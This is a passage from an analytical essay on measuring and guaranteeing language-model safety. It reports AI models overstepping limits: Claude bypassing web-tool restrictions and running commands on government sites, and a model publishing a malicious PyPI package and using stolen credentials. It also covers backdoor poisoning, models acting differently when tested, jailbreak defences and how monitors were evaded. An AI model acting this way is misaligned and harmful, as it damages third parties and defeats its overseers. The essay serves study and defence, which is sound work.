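Gibberish output is easy to plant and fairly harmless. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

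Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous planted behaviour, running an attacker's command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal the problem.

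So we can't rely on clean post-training data to remove what pretraining put in. But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With the less effective trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 20.0% at 0.1%, and another had 1.4% with 2,500 documents. All three sizes of model read the same amount of text, so we can't tell from the study whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters for this behaviour.

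Planted documents must also pass the filters that developers apply to web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a method for tracking whether they do, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they can get through realistic pipelines.

### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find such a behaviour by testing, but even failures without a trigger can be too rare to find. If a model fails on a share p of requests, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This drops to 5% when pN is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After N tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

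$$\frac{3}{N}$$

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million similar requests. A developer would need 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in 100 million requests.

The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts made from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 prompts. Even independent tests can miss rare failures. If one request in a billion contains a trigger, a poisoned model that fails only on those requests has a 99.999% chance of passing 10,000 representative tests.

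A model might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, warn that most tests before release are unrepresentative and generally recognizable as tests. If a model does behave differently when it recognizes a test, even a very large number of passes shows only how it behaves under testing.

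### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures even when none occurred in the test.

For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores

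$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the test.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a p of at least 0.0001, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 0.001. The negative logarithm of p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Along the line, it falls by another quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, and the worst in 10 million about 11%.

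Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

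This is useful, but the forecasts could be far off. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computing power to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular service may receive billions of requests a day.

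Measuring p by repeated sampling takes many samples when p is small. If p is 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples contain no harmful response about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. It creates an unsafe version of the model with activation steering, samples from that version, and weights each harmful response y by P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is the response's probability under the original model and Q(y) is its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates p. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

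### When the forecast is too low

Better estimates of p don't help if the test lacks the prompts that matter. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast needs the line to stay nearly straight far beyond the test data. It also needs the test to include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Even a test drawn from the right distribution can miss them. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about 100.

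The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the measure of risk was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

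Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for a small model was a factor of 3.3. But this training can only correct the forecast for kinds of failure that appear in its data, so I doubt it would help with an unknown trigger.

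### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests representative is to use real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes an older model's last response from recent conversations and has the new model write a replacement. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its predicted rates for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour with the rates after release.

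The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly a factor of ten. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the almost 100% for traditional test prompts.

The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages.

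Users may also send a new model different requests than they sent the old one. OpenAI measured this effect separately and found that most of the largest errors came from imperfect simulation, such as differences in how tools responded, rather than from changes in what users asked. This is good evidence that past requests are fairly representative from one version of ChatGPT to the next. They may be less representative after a major product change, and attackers can adapt their prompts to each new model.

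## Which formal guarantees survive deployment?

Some defences come with theorems that cover attacks nobody has seen yet, which tests on past requests cannot do. Most of these theorems are about something engineers add to the network, such as a vote, an alarm or a program that checks the model's actions, because verifying a large network itself still takes far too much computation.

Every formal guarantee depends on a condition, so it is only as reliable as the grounds for believing that the condition holds. Developers sometimes just assume it does. They can also estimate from data whether it holds, or write software that enforces it.

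### Voting over damaged copies

Automated attacks such as GCG append a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are brittle, so changing a few characters often breaks the attack. Their defence works like this:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random share of the characters in each copy.
3. Let the model answer every copy, and let a classifier judge whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
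4. Follow the majority.

Changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% for two of the three methods of changing them. The defence needs N times as much computation and makes the model's answers to ordinary prompts somewhat worse.

The certificate assumes that the added string is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Let p be the probability that the random changes in one copy include at least k characters of the string. The probability that at least half of the copies are safe is then

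$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\,p^t(1-p)^{N-t}$$

Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the added string, and the defence changes 20 characters in each of ten copies. If 5 changes to that string are enough to break the attack, the probability that each copy is safe is 99.6%, and the vote is almost always right. If it takes 12 changes, that probability falls to 24%, and the vote stops the attack 7% of the time. If it takes more than 20, that probability is zero and the certificate guarantees nothing.

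The formula is correct for any model. But k is a property of the attack, so the attacker controls it.

### Attacks that work through meaning

A jailbreak can also be fluent text, such as a role-play about a scientist who has no safety rules, and such text keeps its meaning when a few letters change.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) tested six defences against attacks of this kind. They ran 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. An AI judge labeled the responses, and three people checked some of the labels. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded without a defence and with two certified defences.

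| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Erase-and-Check deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches these attacks at least as often as the filter catches plain harmful requests. But a role-play prompt doesn't contain a plain request that deleting tokens could recover, and for these prompts the success rate was the same whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

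Pratap and colleagues conclude that a defence can make a model less safe. Their main example is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. The effect could be real, because typos might make a request look less like the ones the model learned to refuse. But the evidence is weak. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03, and one or two such differences would be expected by chance among the study's 30 combinations of model and defence. Erase-and-Check, as described, can only block prompts, so it can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11%. Other differences between the runs must have contributed, and they may also explain some of the other increases.

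The certified defences seem to have made little difference on average, and far less than the choice of model. Four of the six models refused all 100 attacks without any defence.

Three defences without certificates did little better. One paraphrases the prompt before voting, which preserves the harmful meaning, and attacks still succeeded 16.0% of the time on average. Another hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. The average attack success rate was 10.7%, but only because Granite's rate halved, while Phi-4's rose to 36%. A filter for improbable text flagged nothing in 3,000 checks. The attackers in this study didn't know which defence they faced, so attacks designed against a particular defence could succeed more often.

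### How many votes does a certificate need?

A vote shows what happened to N damaged copies, while a certificate is about what would happen to most of the copies that the defence could have made. If all N copies are safe, a standard 95% confidence interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, puts the true share of safe copies at no less than

$$0.025^{1/N}$$

This is 48% for five copies and 54% for six, so, as Pratap and colleagues point out, a defence of this type needs at least six copies to certify a majority, even if the vote is unanimous. With ten copies, at least nine must agree.

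A shortage of votes can't explain the failures in their study, because SmoothLLM used ten copies and the paraphrasing defence used seven. More votes make the estimate more precise without making the random changes any better at breaking an attack.

### An optimal alarm that stayed silent

Attackers can also split a harmful request over several polite messages. To catch this, a monitor can add up evidence over the conversation. After message i, it updates a total

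$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Here ℓ_i is the logarithm of how much more probable the message's suspicion score is in an attack than in a harmless conversation. For a given limit on false alarms, theory guarantees that this rule has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay. The condition is that ℓ_i is negative on average in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins.

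Pratap and colleagues tested the rule on 6,000 four-message conversations. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of them, with rates from 5.0% for OLMo to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all single-message attacks. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the other conversations. Some of those other conversations may have been failed attacks, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But the monitor didn't separate successful attacks from the rest, because the individual messages looked too harmless to increase the total.

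Pratap and colleagues started from a monitoring framework that had reached 93% on its own benchmark, where the individual messages were more suspicious. They added the optimal stopping rule to it. The rule did exactly what the theorem requires, but the data don't meet the theorem's condition.

Because the conditions were stated explicitly, Pratap and colleagues could predict what each failure would look like before they examined the data. An operator can likewise use a defence's stated conditions to predict how it might fail before relying on it.

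### Setting an alarm with conformal methods

Conformal methods need no theory of how attacks work, only a sample of them. Suppose that some program gives every conversation a suspicion score, and a developer wants to miss at most 5% of jailbreaks:

1. Collect 999 conversations that contain jailbreaks, called the calibration cases, and score them.
2. Use the 50th lowest score as the threshold.
3. Stop every new conversation that scores at or above the threshold.

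If a new jailbreak comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks in the lowest 50, which happens 5% of the time.

The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It holds for any scoring program, even if no one understands the network behind it. Unlike the 3/N bound, it doesn't require a test with no failures.

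A guarantee that a detector misses at most 5% of jailbreaks doesn't limit false alarms. If the detector's score were random noise, it would still miss only 5% of jailbreaks, but it would stop 95% of harmless conversations. The 5% is also an average over all jailbreaks. If 4% of jailbreaks use the same trick, the detector could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) applies conformal methods to jailbreaks that develop over several messages. The guarantee held in tests on generated conversations between an attacker and a responder, and the paper's own scores worked better than off-the-shelf jailbreak classifiers. The paper acknowledges that people constantly develop new jailbreaks, so future cases can differ from the calibration cases, and leaves this problem to future work.

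### What happens when the cases change?

A modest change in jailbreaks can make a detector miss many more of them. If their suspicion scores follow a bell curve and a new technique lowers the scores by one standard deviation, the share that the detector misses rises from 5% to 26%.

The guarantee can fail even if users and attackers don't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, changing only the quantization and the temperature after calibration. This changed the scores enough that tests on the original configuration substantially overstated how reliable the method would be in use. A jailbreak detector that gets its scores from a language model could have the same problem, although the study isn't specifically about jailbreaks. Developers can avoid it by recalibrating for every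 version they deploy.

Guarantees are harder to maintain against new attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) discusses methods that calibrate a detector on several sources of jailbreaks at once. If the detector misses at most 5% of the jailbreaks from each source, it also misses at most 5% of any mixture of them, so the developer doesn't need to know how common each source will be. The guarantee still doesn't cover a new technique unlike any mixture of the old ones.

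Other methods adjust the detector's threshold over time, making it stricter after each miss and slightly more lenient after each success. This can keep the long-run error rate near its target even if the data change in arbitrary ways. But the developer has to find out about the misses, and someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it.

### Privacy that doesn't depend on the data

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of the training data can affect the trained model. A training procedure M with some randomness in it is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

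$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, such as one document, and for any set S of possible trained models. With small ε and δ, someone who examines the model can learn very little about whether that unit was in the data.

The usual method for guaranteeing differential privacy modifies each training step. It computes an adjustment for each training example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, adds them up, and then adds random noise. No single example can change the sum by more than the fixed length, and the noise hides a change of that size. The proof then adds up the small leak from every step.

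The guarantee of differentially private training holds for any data, including data an attacker wrote, and whether or not training gets anywhere near an optimum. It also covers everything people later do with the model without going back to the data. For example, a quantized copy is just as private as the original. A software error could still break the guarantee, and the standard proof assumes exact random noise, which a computer can only approximate.

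*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. Many other models have this protection only for their fine-tuning data, which can create a false sense of security, according to the paper. VaultGemma still performs worse than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about 10^−10, and it applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a phone number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would reveal the number with a probability of one in a million. Training with the sequence can raise this probability to at most about 7.4 in a million.

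The privacy guarantee covers each sequence rather than each person. If the same phone number is on ten web pages, the factor of e² becomes e^20, or about 500 million, which is no protection. A long document can also fill several sequences. VaultGemma can therefore learn and repeat private information that appears in many sequences.

The same calculation limits the theorem's protection against poisoning. The theorem bounds the effect of one planted sequence, but Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents. Even if each document fitted into one sequence, the factor would be e^500, or about 10^217. The noise might weaken such an attack in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

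Differential privacy doesn't make a model's answers harmless. A model that fully satisfies the guarantee could still explain how to build a weapon if enough of its training texts did.

### Limits on what untrusted text can trigger

Training can make an AI agent ignore most, but not all, of the instructions that attackers plant in emails or web pages. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead uses ordinary software to restrict what these instructions can do.

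Suppose that a user asks an agent to send the total from the latest invoice to the user's accountant:

1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. A second language model reads the invoice and extracts the total. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
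4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

If the invoice contains a hidden order to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it. But that model can't add a step to the program or call a tool, so at worst the accountant receives a wrong total.

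*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. CaMeL's security therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, arithmetic precision or context length. An ordinary sandbox that permits email can't offer the same guarantee, because an injected instruction could still make the model send private data in a plausible message.

Researchers test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure there than three simpler defences: restricting which tools the agent can use, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. However, the agent completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% without the defence. That tradeoff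 seems reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account.

CaMeL's guarantee is narrow. It assumes a trusted user, so it offers no protection against a user who wants help with a crime. It doesn't ensure that the extracted total is correct. It also depends on someone writing policies that forbid the right actions and still let the agent do its job.

The interpreter must also be correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the use of a restricted form of Python because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow, and it recommends a simpler language built for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies another problem, which arises in systems with several agents. An attacker can plant an instruction in a database that one agent reads, and that agent's message can then pass the instruction to another agent.

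### When the surroundings are not as expected

A proof about a model or the software around it also relies on a description of what the system is connected to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases where Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool.

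*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it might have information. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

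People who run an evaluation usually assume that the model's actions have no effect outside it. That assumption was false here, but the theorems about the network still held. For instance, the bound on how many steps a model can compute without writing anything down is the same whether a form belongs to a test page or to the police.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so they did. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

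Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also blames the models. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't, and stopped only when researchers reran parts of the episode with unambiguous proof that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

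Even finding out how often the assumption had failed was difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which the company found only after further checks. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Safety cases

Nobody can prove that a training run or a new model will cause no harm, so OpenAI wants to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes these as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls them an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

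In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects models at each stage from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

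The measures in that summary could support a safety case for a training run along these lines:

- **The model can't reach the internet.** Three layers of isolation separate it from the network, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out.
- **If it does get out, OpenAI will notice.** Monitors watch everything its frontier models write during research. When a model reached the internet through a configuration error on September 20, they detected it within 15 minutes.
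- **OpenAI can stop it quickly.** A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Each claim rests on tests and past incidents, and a single counterexample could refute it. The September incident refuted an earlier version of the first claim, and OpenAI responded by adding two independent barriers. The incident also exposed a gap between the other two claims, because people began to investigate three minutes after the detection but took about two and a half more hours to stop the job. The 35-second figure covers only the time after the order to stop. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when a monitor detects internet access.

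The argument also depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 cases if their failures are unrelated, but once in 100 if the failures have the same cause. In Anthropic's tests, the mistaken reasoning that accompanied the Mythos 5 attack would also have caused one type of monitor to miss it, because the monitor read that reasoning and treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.
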